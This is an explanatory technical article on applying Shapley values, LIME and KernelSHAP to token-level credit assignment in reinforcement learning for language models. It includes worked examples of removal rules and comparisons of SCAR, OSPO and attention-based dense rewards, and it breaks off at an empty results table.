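# Shapley and LIME attribution for credit assignment in language-model reinforcement learning

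## The credit problem and two ways of attributing a score

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding how much each part of a trajectory contributed to its reward. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program (the policy) acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. A trajectory is the record of one run, such as a game of chess or, for a language model, a written answer, a conversation or a long session with software tools. The reward often arrives only at the end, so a chess program that wins after forty moves receives one reward for the whole game, with no indication of how much each move contributed.

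Language models have the same problem over much longer sequences. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field up to July 2026, puts the length of a solution at about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) for an easy mathematics problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem. When a model works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, a run can last for a hundred turns. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run. Such a run typically ends with a single verdict of success or failure.

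Zhang counts 56 methods designed mainly to divide such a verdict more finely. A few of them borrow tools from explainable machine learning, a field where researchers had long studied which parts of an input a model's output depends on. These tools produce attributions, which give each part of the input a number for its share in the output. Two 2025 papers applied these tools to training language models. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues) used both SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, and LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues) used only the Shapley value. An attribution of this kind can be right about the scoring function and still be a poor guide to what caused the outcome, so its accuracy on each needs a separate test.

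### One score for a whole response

Cao and colleagues describe a language model's token-by-token writing as a standard decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is always the old one with that token added, with no randomness involved. The run ends when the model emits an end marker or reaches a maximum length.

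The reward comes from one of two places. For mathematics or code a program can often check the answer, and the reward is 1 or 0. For open-ended writing no such check exists, and developers use a reward model, a network trained on human preferences that gives a response one score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, $y_c$ (chosen by a human judge) and $y_r$ (rejected), and training adjusts the scores $r$ so that the formula

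$$P(y_c \text{ preferred to } y_r) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}}$$

matches the judges' choices. Only the difference between two scores matters here. Adding 5 to every score would leave every probability as it was, so a score of 2.1 means little until one knows what other responses get.

Training on this score alone tends to pull the policy far from ordinary language, and developers therefore add a small penalty at each token. It compares the probability that the policy gave the token with the probability that a frozen reference model would have given it. The reward at step $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is then

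$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the last term is zero everywhere except at the final token. The penalty gives each token some feedback of its own, but that feedback concerns only how unusual the token was. Everything about quality sits in one number at the end.

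### What PPO and GRPO do with the score

PPO (proximal policy optimization) was the usual algorithm in the first years of training on human feedback. It trains a value network alongside the policy to estimate the expected future reward from any state, which here is an unfinished response. For each token, PPO computes the reward-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step onward, and subtracts the value network's prediction from before the token appeared. The result estimates the token's advantage, which is how much higher the expected return is with that token than the policy's average from the same state. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, while limiting how far one update can move the policy.

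If the three-token response "I like apples" scores 2.1 and we ignore the penalty, the reward-to-go is 2.1 at every token, because the whole reward comes at the end. If the value network predicted 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2 before the three tokens, their advantages are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9. These differ only because the value network's predictions differ. Another common estimate subtracts each prediction from the next one and uses the actual reward only at the end. It gives 0.1, −0.3 and 0.9, so "like" is now discouraged instead of encouraged. In practice PPO blends the two kinds of estimate, so its credit is only as good as how well the value network predicts the final score from a partial response. Zhang notes that the quality of these predictions remains in dispute.

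GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value network. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ responses, each response $i$ receives its reward $R_i$, and the advantage is the reward measured against the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

GRPO assigns this same number to every token of response $i$. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are correct, the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so each token in the correct answers gets +1 and each token in the wrong answers gets −1. If a correct answer contains a false start two thousand tokens long, those tokens also get +1.

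Giving every token in a response the same advantage works better than it sounds, because a harmless filler phrase appears in good and bad answers alike, so its positive and negative scores roughly cancel over many samples, while a helpful step appears more often in good answers. The resulting signal is noisy, especially for longer responses. Zhang considers the uniform advantage crude but serviceable for shorter trajectories and increasingly uninformative for agents, where one wrong tool call at turn 3 brings the same penalty on dozens of correct actions after it.

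PPO and GRPO both take the reward model's score as given. But anyone with access to the reward model can run it again on any text, so they can remove a word from the response and see how the score changes. LIME and the Shapley value are two ways of organising many such trials.

### LIME

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain a single prediction of any model using only the model's outputs. They assume that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may still be close to linear near one input. LIME therefore makes perturbed copies of that input and fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the complex model's outputs on them.

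For a text the procedure begins by giving each word a switch, 1 for present and 0 for absent, so that the original is a row of ones. LIME then makes a perturbed copy by drawing at random how many words to keep and which ones, and repeats this many times; Ribeiro and colleagues quote running times for 5,000 copies. The model under study scores each copy. Each copy $z$ also receives a weight according to how close it is to the original $x$,

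$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance (cosine distance for text) and $\sigma$ is a width that the user picks. A copy with one word missing counts heavily, one with most of its words missing counts for little. Finally LIME looks for the linear function $g$ of the switches that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

with $f$ the model's score and $z'$ the row of switches for copy $z$, subject to a cap of $K$ words with non-zero coefficients. The cap keeps the explanation short enough to read. Solving the capped problem exactly is impractical, so LIME first picks $K$ words with the lasso, a regression method that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits those words by ordinary weighted least squares. The coefficients are the attributions.

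Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one post, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which came from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The attributions showed that the classifier relied on an accidental pattern in its data. They were useful because they described the classifier, including its flaws, but they would have taught a developer nothing about atheism. Similarly, if a reward model has learned to favor an irrelevant phrase, a faithful attribution will give that phrase a high score.

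LIME's original paper describes the method's limits. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no linear surrogate will be faithful, though one can measure the misfit on the perturbed copies. The choices of kernel, kernel width and cap also rest on judgement.

### The Shapley value

The second approach starts from the question of how players who cooperate should divide their joint payoff. Lloyd Shapley gave his answer in a 1953 paper, which Roth later reprinted in *The Shapley Value*. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the Shapley value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

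The set-up needs a set $N$ of $n$ players and a rule $v(S)$, the value function of the game, that gives each coalition $S$ of players a score. (It has nothing to do with PPO's value network beyond the name.) When a response is the thing under study, a player is a unit that receives credit, such as a token or a phrase, and a coalition is a subset of the players that one treats as present while treating the others as absent. Scoring a coalition therefore requires a removal rule, a decision on what to put where the absent players stood. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

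$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the amount $i$ adds by joining $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ when the players arrive one by one in random order, since this happens in $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ possible orders. The formula therefore averages the marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders of arrival.

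Koo and colleagues illustrate this with a toy reward model and the sentence "I like apples", replacing absent tokens by a mask symbol. The eight coalitions have these scores:

| Tokens present | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| I, like, apples | 2.1 |

In two of the six possible orders "I" comes first, and it adds 0.3. In one order it follows "like" alone and adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. In one it follows "apples" alone and adds 1.3 − 1.2 = 0.1. In the last two it arrives after both and adds 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4. The average is

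$$\phi_{\text{I}} = \tfrac13(0.3) + \tfrac16(0.4) + \tfrac16(0.1) + \tfrac13(0.4) = 0.317.$$

The same sum gives 0.617 for "like" and 1.167 for "apples". The three add up to 2.1, the score of the full sentence. (Readers who check this against the appendix by Koo and colleagues will find 0.6 − 0.2 and 1.0 − 0.7 where the table requires 1.3 − 1.2 and 2.1 − 1.7. These are misprints, and the authors' totals agree with the table up to rounding.)

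That the numbers add up is no accident of this table. It is the first of the axioms from which one can derive the Shapley value, and *Advances in Value Theory* lists four:

- Efficiency: the values of all players sum to the worth of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same share.
- Additivity: if one adds two games together, coalition by coalition, each player's share in the combined game is its share in the first plus its share in the second.
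- Null player: someone who adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.

By convention, game theorists give the empty coalition a worth of 0. Here the empty coalition is the fully masked sentence, and a reward model will give it a nonzero score. Efficiency therefore means that the attributions sum to the full sentence's score minus the fully masked sentence's score.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms, and the proof also shows how it divides joint contributions. Any game is a sum of elementary games, each of which has a fixed value when every member of one particular group is present and zero otherwise. In an elementary game, players outside the group are null players and get zero, the members are interchangeable and get equal shares, and efficiency fixes the total. By additivity, a player's share of the full game is the sum of its shares in the elementary games. For "I like apples",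 the elementary games have values of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.2 for the single tokens; 0.1 for "I" with "like", which score 0.9 together but 0.8 when their separate scores are added; −0.2 for "I" with "apples"; 0 for "like" with "apples"; and 0.2 for all three together. "I" gets its own 0.3, half of 0.1, half of −0.2 and a third of 0.2, which again makes 0.317.

The Shapley value splits joint effects evenly. This is the only division that satisfies the axioms, but it may not suit a sentence. Symmetry treats the players as interchangeable, even though words in a sentence have a fixed order. The average also includes orders of arrival that the policy never followed when writing, such as "apples" before "I".

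### KernelSHAP, and where the two methods part

LIME fits a line and the Shapley value averages over orders, and on the face of it they have little in common. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that they are closely related. Both produce an explanation of the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

a constant plus one number for each feature that is switched on, where $M$ is the number of features. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties. Local accuracy requires $g$ to match the model exactly on the original input; with $\phi_0$ equal to the score of the empty input, this is efficiency under another name. Missingness gives no attribution to a feature that the original input lacks. Consistency covers the case in which a model changes so that some feature contributes as much as before or more, whatever the other features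 are: its attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley values have all three, and Lundberg and Lee gave the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) to the version in which the score of a coalition is the model's expected output given the features present.

It follows that some choice of weights must turn LIME's regression into a calculation of Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee found it. One removes the cap on the number of features and gives a copy with $|z'|$ features present the weight

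$$\pi(z') = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}.$$

This method, KernelSHAP, gives infinite weight to the empty copy and the complete one, which in practice means that the fitted line must pass exactly through both. The weights in between are symmetric. With ten features, a copy with one feature present and a copy with nine have the same weight, 70 times that of a copy with five. LIME's kernel instead gives more weight to copies near the original and little to a copy with only one word left.

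The appendix by Koo and colleagues gives a different weight for this regression, the fraction from the Shapley formula. That fraction should multiply marginal contributions. As a regression weight, it is undefined for the complete sentence because it would include the factorial of −1, and the complete sentence is one of the two points that the line must pass through.

With three tokens the KernelSHAP weight is 1/3 for all six copies between the empty and the full sentence, which makes the comparison with an ordinary fit simple. Take the eight scores in the table, give them all equal weight and fit a line with a constant term. Each coefficient is then the mean score of the four copies that contain the token minus the mean of the four that lack it. For "I" that is 1.15 − 0.85 = 0.30; for "like" it is 0.60 and for "apples" 1.15. They sum to 2.05, and 0.05 of the reward has gone missing. (With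 no constant term, as in the formula that Ribeiro and colleagues print, the coefficients are 0.2875, 0.5875 and 1.1375 and the gap is wider.)

The missing 0.05 comes from the bonus of 0.2 that appears only when all three tokens are present. The Shapley value distributes the whole bonus, a third to each token. The equal-weight fit gives each token a quarter and leaves the remaining quarter in the fit's error, but it matches the eight scores better overall. Its squared errors sum to 0.035, against 0.057 for the Shapley values, which are exact for the copies with no tokens or all three and less accurate for those with one or two. A developer therefore has some reason to prefer the equal-weight fit for predicting how the score responds to edits, and Shapley for distributing the full reward.

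LIME gives more weight to copies closer to the full sentence, which an equal-weight fit does not do. As the width $\sigma$ shrinks, the fit depends increasingly on the full sentence and the three copies with one token missing, and each coefficient approaches the drop in score when only that token is removed.

| Token | Shapley value | Equal-weight surrogate | Surrogate with a very narrow kernel |
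|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.317 | 0.30 | 0.4 |
| like | 0.617 | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| apples | 1.167 | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.05 | 2.4 |

Lundberg and Lee state that LIME's regression, with its heuristic choices, does not recover the Shapley values and violates local accuracy, consistency or both. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) likewise treats local accuracy as the property that separates SHAP from the original LIME.

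On three tokens the disagreement is small, and all the methods rank "apples" first and "I" last. It can be much larger in other cases. Suppose a proof has ten steps, all necessary, and a checker gives 1 for the complete proof and 0 if any step is missing. The Shapley value gives each step 0.1. The equal-weight surrogate gives each step 1/512, because only one in 512 of the copies that contain a given step also contains the other nine, so the ten credits add up to about 2% of the reward. The surrogate with a very narrow kernel gives each step close to 1, because removing any single step from the complete proof lowers the score from 1 to 0, so its credits add up to nearly ten times the reward.

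## What counts as a part, and what it means to remove it

The Shapley value and the two surrogates disagreed about the ten-step proof, even though all three used the same table of coalition scores. Such a table depends on the choice of players and the removal rule. A token has no Shapley value until both are fixed, and changing either one can change the value.

In SHAP, the software most people use for these calculations, the removal rule is an explicit choice. According to the package's tutorial *Using custom functions and tokenizers*, an explainer needs both a model and a masker, the component that specifies how to hide parts of the input. The package cannot infer a masker for a user's own scoring function, so the user has to supply one.

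### Choosing the players

Tokens are the obvious players, and Koo and colleagues use them. Cao and colleagues use tokens for very short responses, grammatical phrases for medium ones, and sentences for long ones. They find the phrases with a constituency parser, which breaks a sentence into nested units such as noun phrases and verb phrases. The developer chooses the unit, and smaller units give finer-grained credit but require more computation.

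In *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (OSPO), Nath, Garakani and colleagues (2026) train a language model to expand a shopper's request into a better search query, using phrases as the players. A typical query for their fashion data has five to eight phrases. When they use OSPO to train a model to summarise a customer's preferences, the players are sentences.

Grouping tokens into larger units changes the credit as well as the amount of computation. In the "I like apples" table, "apples" had a Shapley value of 1.167. If "I like" is a single player, there are only two orders of arrival. "Apples" adds 1.2 when it comes first and 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 when it comes second, so its value rises to 1.2, and "I like" gets 0.9 instead of the combined 0.933 its two tokens received as separate players. The shift is much larger in the ten-step proof, where each step gets 0.1 when all ten are separate players.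 If a parser joins the first nine steps into one segment, there are two players, both necessary, and the last step gets 0.5.

Some of the text may also be outside the game. In OSPO's search task, the model writes out its reasoning before giving its final query, but only phrases of that query are players. In the summary task, the players are sentences of the reasoning. Text outside the game is either held fixed or withheld from the scorer in every coalition, so it cannot receive attribution of its own, however much it influenced the text that followed.

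### Four removal rules

Suppose that "like" is absent from "I like apples". The scorer then reads one of the following.

| Removal rule | What the scorer reads | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Blank filling | "I", a gap, "apples" | Cao and colleagues |
| Mask symbol | "I", a symbol for a hidden word, "apples" | Koo and colleagues |
| Deletion | "I apples" | Nath and colleagues |
| Regeneration | "I eat apples", "I hate apples" and so on, with the scores averaged | Cao and colleagues, as an ideal |

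The formula that Cao and colleagues print for SCAR joins the present units together, which reads like deletion, but their implementation leaves those units in their original order and fills the other positions with empty spaces. They compute the values with the SHAP package, which has a different default for text. According to its documentation, SHAP replaces a hidden token with the tokenizer's own mask token, or with "…" if the tokenizer has none. Another option replaces a whole run of hidden tokens with a single mask. A programmer who rebuilt SCAR from the formula, or who left the package on its defaults, would therefore compute Shapley values for a different game.

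A mask symbol suits a model that learned language by filling in masked words, because that model has learned that the symbol stands for an unknown word. The reward models in the experiments by Koo and colleagues come from the OpenLLaMA and Llama 3.2 families, which learned by predicting the next token. To these models, a mask symbol is normally an odd string in the middle of a sentence, and the score may partly reflect how odd it is.

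Deletion avoids strange symbols but can produce a fluent sentence with a new meaning. Without "not", "the film was not bad" becomes "the film was bad". Deletion also shortens the text, so if a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, every part gets some credit just for adding length. Replacing parts with blanks or separate masks would hide some of that effect.

These drawbacks matter little for OSPO's search task. The scorer is a retriever, which ranks products by their similarity to the query, and the reward measures how high the right products rank. Nath and colleagues use the example of a query with three phrases, "blue midi dress", "summer wedding" and "elegant style". The first phrase alone might score 0.6, the first two 0.85 and all three 0.82, so "summer wedding" adds 0.25 and "elegant style" then subtracts 0.03. A shopper could have typed any of these partial queries. Queries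 in the Amazon dataset that Nath and colleagues use average about 3.8 words, so a phrase or two looks much like the retriever's normal input.

Regeneration is the most demanding of the four. Cao and colleagues write that a coalition's score would ideally be the expected reward when its units stay fixed and the current policy samples the rest. The scorer would then receive only complete texts, and a missing segment would mean "whatever the policy might have written here". They call their own blank filling a practical approximation to this ideal.

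### Scores for unfinished text

The quality of that approximation depends on how the reward model scores text with missing parts. The model is trained only on finished responses, so nothing in its training constrains its score for "I [gap] apples". Cao and colleagues report that their reward model for summaries agrees with human judges on about 74% of validation pairs, but that figure covers only finished summaries. With ten players, 1,023 of the 1,024 coalitions are incomplete responses.

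A second reward model could give "I like apples" the same 2.1 as the first but score every incomplete version 0. If the two models agree on all other finished responses, comparing finished responses cannot tell them apart, and ordinary training with either would teach a policy the same thing. But the Shapley values for the three tokens are 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167 under the first model and 0.7 each under the second. Both sets sum to 2.1, as efficiency requires, so checking the sum does not show whether the scores for incomplete versions are meaningful.

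Nath and colleagues raise this objection against SCAR, arguing that it needs a reward model that can score partial completions and that standard preference reward models do not meet this requirement. The objection seems right in principle, though its force varies by task. A sentiment classifier can probably score fragments well enough, since "powerful and moving" is praise with or without the rest of the review. Scoring helpfulness is harder when the model is given only half an answer.

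Their own summary task has the same difficulty. The scorer there is a reward model rather than a retriever, and it was trained on better and worse summaries, but OSPO uses it to score selected sentences from a longer text. OSPO reduces the problem by scoring only runs of neighbouring segments, partly to keep the text coherent (performance collapsed when Nath and colleagues lifted this restriction in the search task). A run of neighbouring sentences is closer to a finished summary than scattered words among blanks, but the reward model still was not trained on such text.

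A program that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem is an extreme case. Its score for a partial solution depends only on whether the answer line is present. Cao and colleagues list such checkers among SCAR's limitations, because the method assumes the scorer can assess partial sequences meaningfully.

### A maths answer in three segments

In an invented example, a correct solution consists of a key idea *a*, some algebra *b* and an answer line *c*. A checker gives 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise.

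Under deletion, the four coalitions that contain the answer line, *c*, score 1 and the four without it score 0. Adding *c* always raises the score by 1, and adding *a* or *b* never changes it, so the Shapley values are 0 for *a*, 0 for *b* and 1 for *c*. These values are correct and satisfy every axiom, but they don't help training because the whole reward is still at the end of the response, where it already was.

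Under regeneration, the policy rewrites the missing segments many times, and a coalition's score is the share of attempts that end in a correct answer.

| Segments kept | Share correct |
|---|---|
| none | 0.2 |
| *a* | 0.6 |
| *b* | 0.2 |
| *a* and *b* | 0.9 |
| any set that includes *c* | 1 |

The policy solves the problem one time in five from scratch. The key idea raises this to 0.6. The algebra is no help on its own but adds 0.3 once the idea is there. Applying the Shapley formula gives

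$$\phi_a = \tfrac13(0.6-0.2) + \tfrac16(0.9-0.2) + \tfrac16(1-1) + \tfrac13(1-1) = 0.25,$$

$$\phi_b = \tfrac13(0.2-0.2) + \tfrac16(0.9-0.6) + \tfrac16(1-1) + \tfrac13(1-1) = 0.05,$$

$$\phi_c = \tfrac13(1-0.2) + \tfrac16(1-0.6) + \tfrac16(1-0.2) + \tfrac13(1-0.9) = 0.50.$$

The checker, the solution and the formula are the same, and only the removal rule has changed. The key idea now gets a quarter of a point. The answer line still gets the largest share, because in half of the orders it comes before the idea, which then adds nothing to the score.

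Unlike deletion, regeneration also adds sampling noise. With ten attempts for each coalition without *c*, the estimate of the algebra's value has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the value itself, 0.05. A hundred attempts per coalition reduce the error to about 0.02. The policy must write every attempt in full, which is presumably why Cao and colleagues used blanks instead.

### What an empty response is worth

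Under regeneration, the three values sum to 0.8 rather than 1 because the policy would have scored 0.2 with no parts kept. This value of the empty coalition is the policy's average reward on the prompt, which GRPO estimates with its group mean. The attributions therefore sum to the response's advantage over that average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

The published methods do not measure the empty coalition this way. Cao and colleagues define its score as 0, and Koo and colleagues give the fully masked sentence 0 in their example. Nath and colleagues set it to 0 "by convention" for search. The assumption is harmless there because a search without a query finds nothing.

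For a reward model, 0 is an arbitrary point on the scale, because only the differences between scores matter. The empty coalition enters each player's formula once, with weight $1/n$, so if a blank response would score $e$ and the method sets that score to 0, every player's value shifts by $e/n$.

Suppose a blank response scores −3 and there are six phrases. Setting the empty coalition's value to 0 instead lowers every phrase's value by 0.5. The phrases keep the same ranking, but one that should get +0.3 gets −0.2, and a comma that contributes nothing gets −0.5. In the maths example, using 0 instead of 0.2 raises each segment's value by 0.067, so the algebra's value more than doubles, from 0.05 to 0.117.

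Rescaling can move the zero point too. For the summary task, Nath and colleagues map reward-model scores from a range of −5 to 10 onto a range of 0 to 1, so a raw score of −5 becomes 0 and a raw score of 0 becomes one third. In a footnote, they allow a negative baseline for this task, which is a reasonable exception. A negative baseline would correspond to a raw score below −5, the lower bound they estimated from their dataset.

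### Conditional or interventional removal

Researchers in explainable machine learning had argued about removal for years before anyone applied it to rewards. They agreed that one should replace an absent feature with random draws and average the results. They disagreed about which distribution to draw from. With $f$ for the scorer, $x_S$ for the parts present and $X_{\bar S}$ for random replacements of the absent parts, the two candidates are

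$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The conditional version draws replacements that fit the parts present. The interventional version draws them without regard to those parts, as if an experimenter reached in and set some inputs by hand. (It also goes by the name "marginal", as in the subtitle of *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024).)

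Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their software used the interventional one as an easier approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional version, not the conditional one, is conceptually right, and that attempts to "improve" the software by bringing it closer to the definition are flawed.

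A small example supports interventional removal. Suppose a policy opens half of its answers with "Great question!" and closes those same answers with "I hope this helps". The reward model gives 1 to answers with the closing phrase and 0 to the rest, whatever the opening. Under conditional removal, an answer that keeps the opening always gets the closing too, so the opening alone scores 1, against 0.5 for the empty coalition. Each phrase then has a Shapley value of 0.25, even though the opening has no effect on the reward. Under interventional removal, the opening alone scores 0.5, so its Shapley value is 0 and the closing phrase gets 0.5. Interventional removal is therefore the better choice for finding out what the reward model responds to.

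The same example can be used to argue for conditional removal. Showing that the reward model's score doesn't depend on the opening requires scoring answers that have the opening but lack the closing, and this policy never writes such answers. The reward model may behave erratically on them for the same reason it may behave erratically on text with holes. An interventional attribution can therefore depend heavily on texts that will never occur, while a conditional one uses only realistic texts. However, conditional removal requires a model of which texts are realistic, and it can give a phrase credit merely because it tends to appear with another phrase that affects the score.

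Replacing a part with a blank or a mask symbol is interventional, because the replacement doesn't depend on the rest of the text. But these methods use a single replacement instead of averaging over many. According to SHAP's documentation, its text masker returns a single sample, "so there is no expectation averaging". No policy would write the resulting text, so the objection about unrealistic inputs applies most strongly to these methods.

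*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option. It points out that "interventional" values, in the sense of Janzing and colleagues, explain the prediction algorithm and ignore how the features influence one another in the world. Its "causal" values include those influences, using Judea Pearl's rules for calculating the effects of setting a variable by hand. The influences are uncertain in most applications but known in a language model's response, because the policy writes from left to right, so an earlier segment can affect a later one but not the reverse.

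The maths answer separates all the options. Assume that the algebra *b* only ever appears in solutions that began with the idea *a*.

| Removal rule | Idea *a* | Algebra *b* | Answer *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Interventional | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Causal | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

In the interventional row, a missing answer line is drawn independently of the idea and the algebra, so neither can get any credit. This correctly describes the checker. The causal row uses the regeneration worked out above. Setting the algebra by hand doesn't change the idea before it, and the policy continues from the resulting text. In the conditional row, keeping the algebra implies that the idea was there too, so the score for *b* alone rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The algebra then gets about twice as much credit as the idea, largely because it is evidence of the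 idea. This would be a strange training signal for a policy that has trouble finding the idea.

Cao and colleagues describe an ideal of fixing some units and sampling the rest from the policy, which could mean either of the last two rows. Ordinary left-to-right generation gives the causal row. The conditional row would instead require the policy to fill in an idea to match algebra that comes after it. For training, the causal row seems the better choice, since the policy needs to learn what its own choices led to.

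A related proposal, asymmetric Shapley values, drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. *Causal Shapley Values* treats this restriction as a separate choice that can be combined with either conditional or causal removal, and argues that using causal knowledge does not require it. In a written answer, only the order *a*, *b*, *c* qualifies. Every coalition formed in that order is a beginning of the response, so conditional and causal removal give it the same score. The credits are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the gains in expected reward at each step.

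## Turning a reward model's attributions into token rewards

PPO takes one reward per token. A developer who has attributions for the parts of a response must therefore decide at which token to pay each one, and how much of the original reward to leave at the end. The methods that researchers published in 2024 and 2025 all use some version of the same rule. Leaving out the usual penalty, the reward at token $t$ is

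$$R_t = \alpha\, c_t + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y),$$

where $c_t$ is the credit for that token and $\alpha$ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0$ the whole reward sits on the last token, an arrangement known as sparse reward. With $\alpha=1$ the credits replace it. The credits add up to the response's score, so the total is the same for every $\alpha$. Each paper offers a proof that the optimal policy stays the same too, which the next section examines.

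### Attention-based credit

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes the earliest of these methods, attention-based credit, which divides the reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights. Reward models are usually transformers, which process a text by mixing information between tokens, and attention weights set how much each token contributes to the mix. The method takes the last layer's weights at the position where the model computes its score, averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. A token with 5% of the attention gets 5% of the reward. The reward model already computes these weights to score the response, so the credits need almost no extra computation.

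Chan and colleagues tested this on three tasks that later papers reused. GPT-2, a small language model, wrote positive film reviews, and a sentiment classifier trained on IMDB reviews scored them. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. For dialogue, a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model answered requests from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers. The comparison included an even spread, which gives every token the same share of the reward. The average rewards during training were as follows.

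| Task | Sparse | Even spread | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

Spreading the reward evenly over the tokens uses no information about which words mattered, but in dialogue it gained 0.66 points over sparse reward, compared with 0.77 for attention. On summaries, the margins of error overlap. How the reward was distributed made a big difference only for film reviews.

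A second experiment by Chan and colleagues supports this reading. They forced the film reviews to different lengths, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training on sparse reward became less stable as the reviews grew, and runs often collapsed after finding a good policy. Every version that gave a reward at each token stayed stable, including the one that spread the reward evenly. (They did little tuning, so training on sparse reward might have been stable with other settings.) Some of the benefit of token rewards therefore comes from rewarding every token, whether or not the rewards are accurate.

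Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the response's score. If a good answer contains a bad sentence with high attention weights, that sentence gets a large reward. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that attribution methods that can detect negative contributions might do better, though they would need more computation.

### SCAR

Cao and colleagues use Shapley values, which can be negative, in place of attention. They also object that researchers dispute whether attention explains a model's output at all, and that attention weights from the last layer don't reflect what happened in earlier layers. Their example is a film review that first calls some scenes disturbing and then calls the story powerful and moving. Attention gives a large share of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to the early words. SCAR gives +4.0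 to "moving" and +2.2 to "powerful", while several tokens in the opening clause get negative values, as low as −1.8.

SCAR treats tokens, phrases or sentences as the players. To save computation, it approximates their Shapley values with Owen values, a variant that averages only over orderings that keep predefined groups together. It then assigns each segment's value as a reward to the segment's last token, so the tokens in a four-token phrase worth 0.8 receive rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8.

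The first three tokens of that phrase still benefit, because PPO's update uses the reward-to-go. In the "I like apples" example from the first section, with $\alpha=1$, SCAR assigns rewards of 0.317, 0.617 and 1.167, so the rewards-to-go are 2.1, 1.783 and 1.167. "I" still gets credit for everything that follows it, but unlike with sparse reward, "apples" no longer gets credit for "I" and "like". PPO's other estimate, which compares the value network's successive predictions, now also includes the token's own reward. Because PPO blends the two estimates, a token's own reward counts for more than the rewards that come after it.

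Cao and colleagues compared SCAR with sparse reward, an even spread and attention-based credit on the same three kinds of task:

- GPT-2 small wrote film reviews of 16 to 24 tokens, with $\alpha=0.8$.
- Pythia-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, wrote summaries of about 53 tokens, with $\alpha=1$.
- OpenLLaMA-7B wrote answers of up to 256 tokens to the Anthropic requests, with $\alpha=0.8$.

The SCAR experiments on reviews and dialogue used the code from the attention paper. The summary experiments used a different codebase because of trouble reproducing that paper's results, so the summary scores in the two papers are on different scales. All methods used PPO and started from the same checkpoint. The table gives the mean reward on test prompts over five random seeds. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis proposal by one of SCAR's authors,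 repeats these results without new experiments.

| Task | Sparse | Even spread | Attention | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
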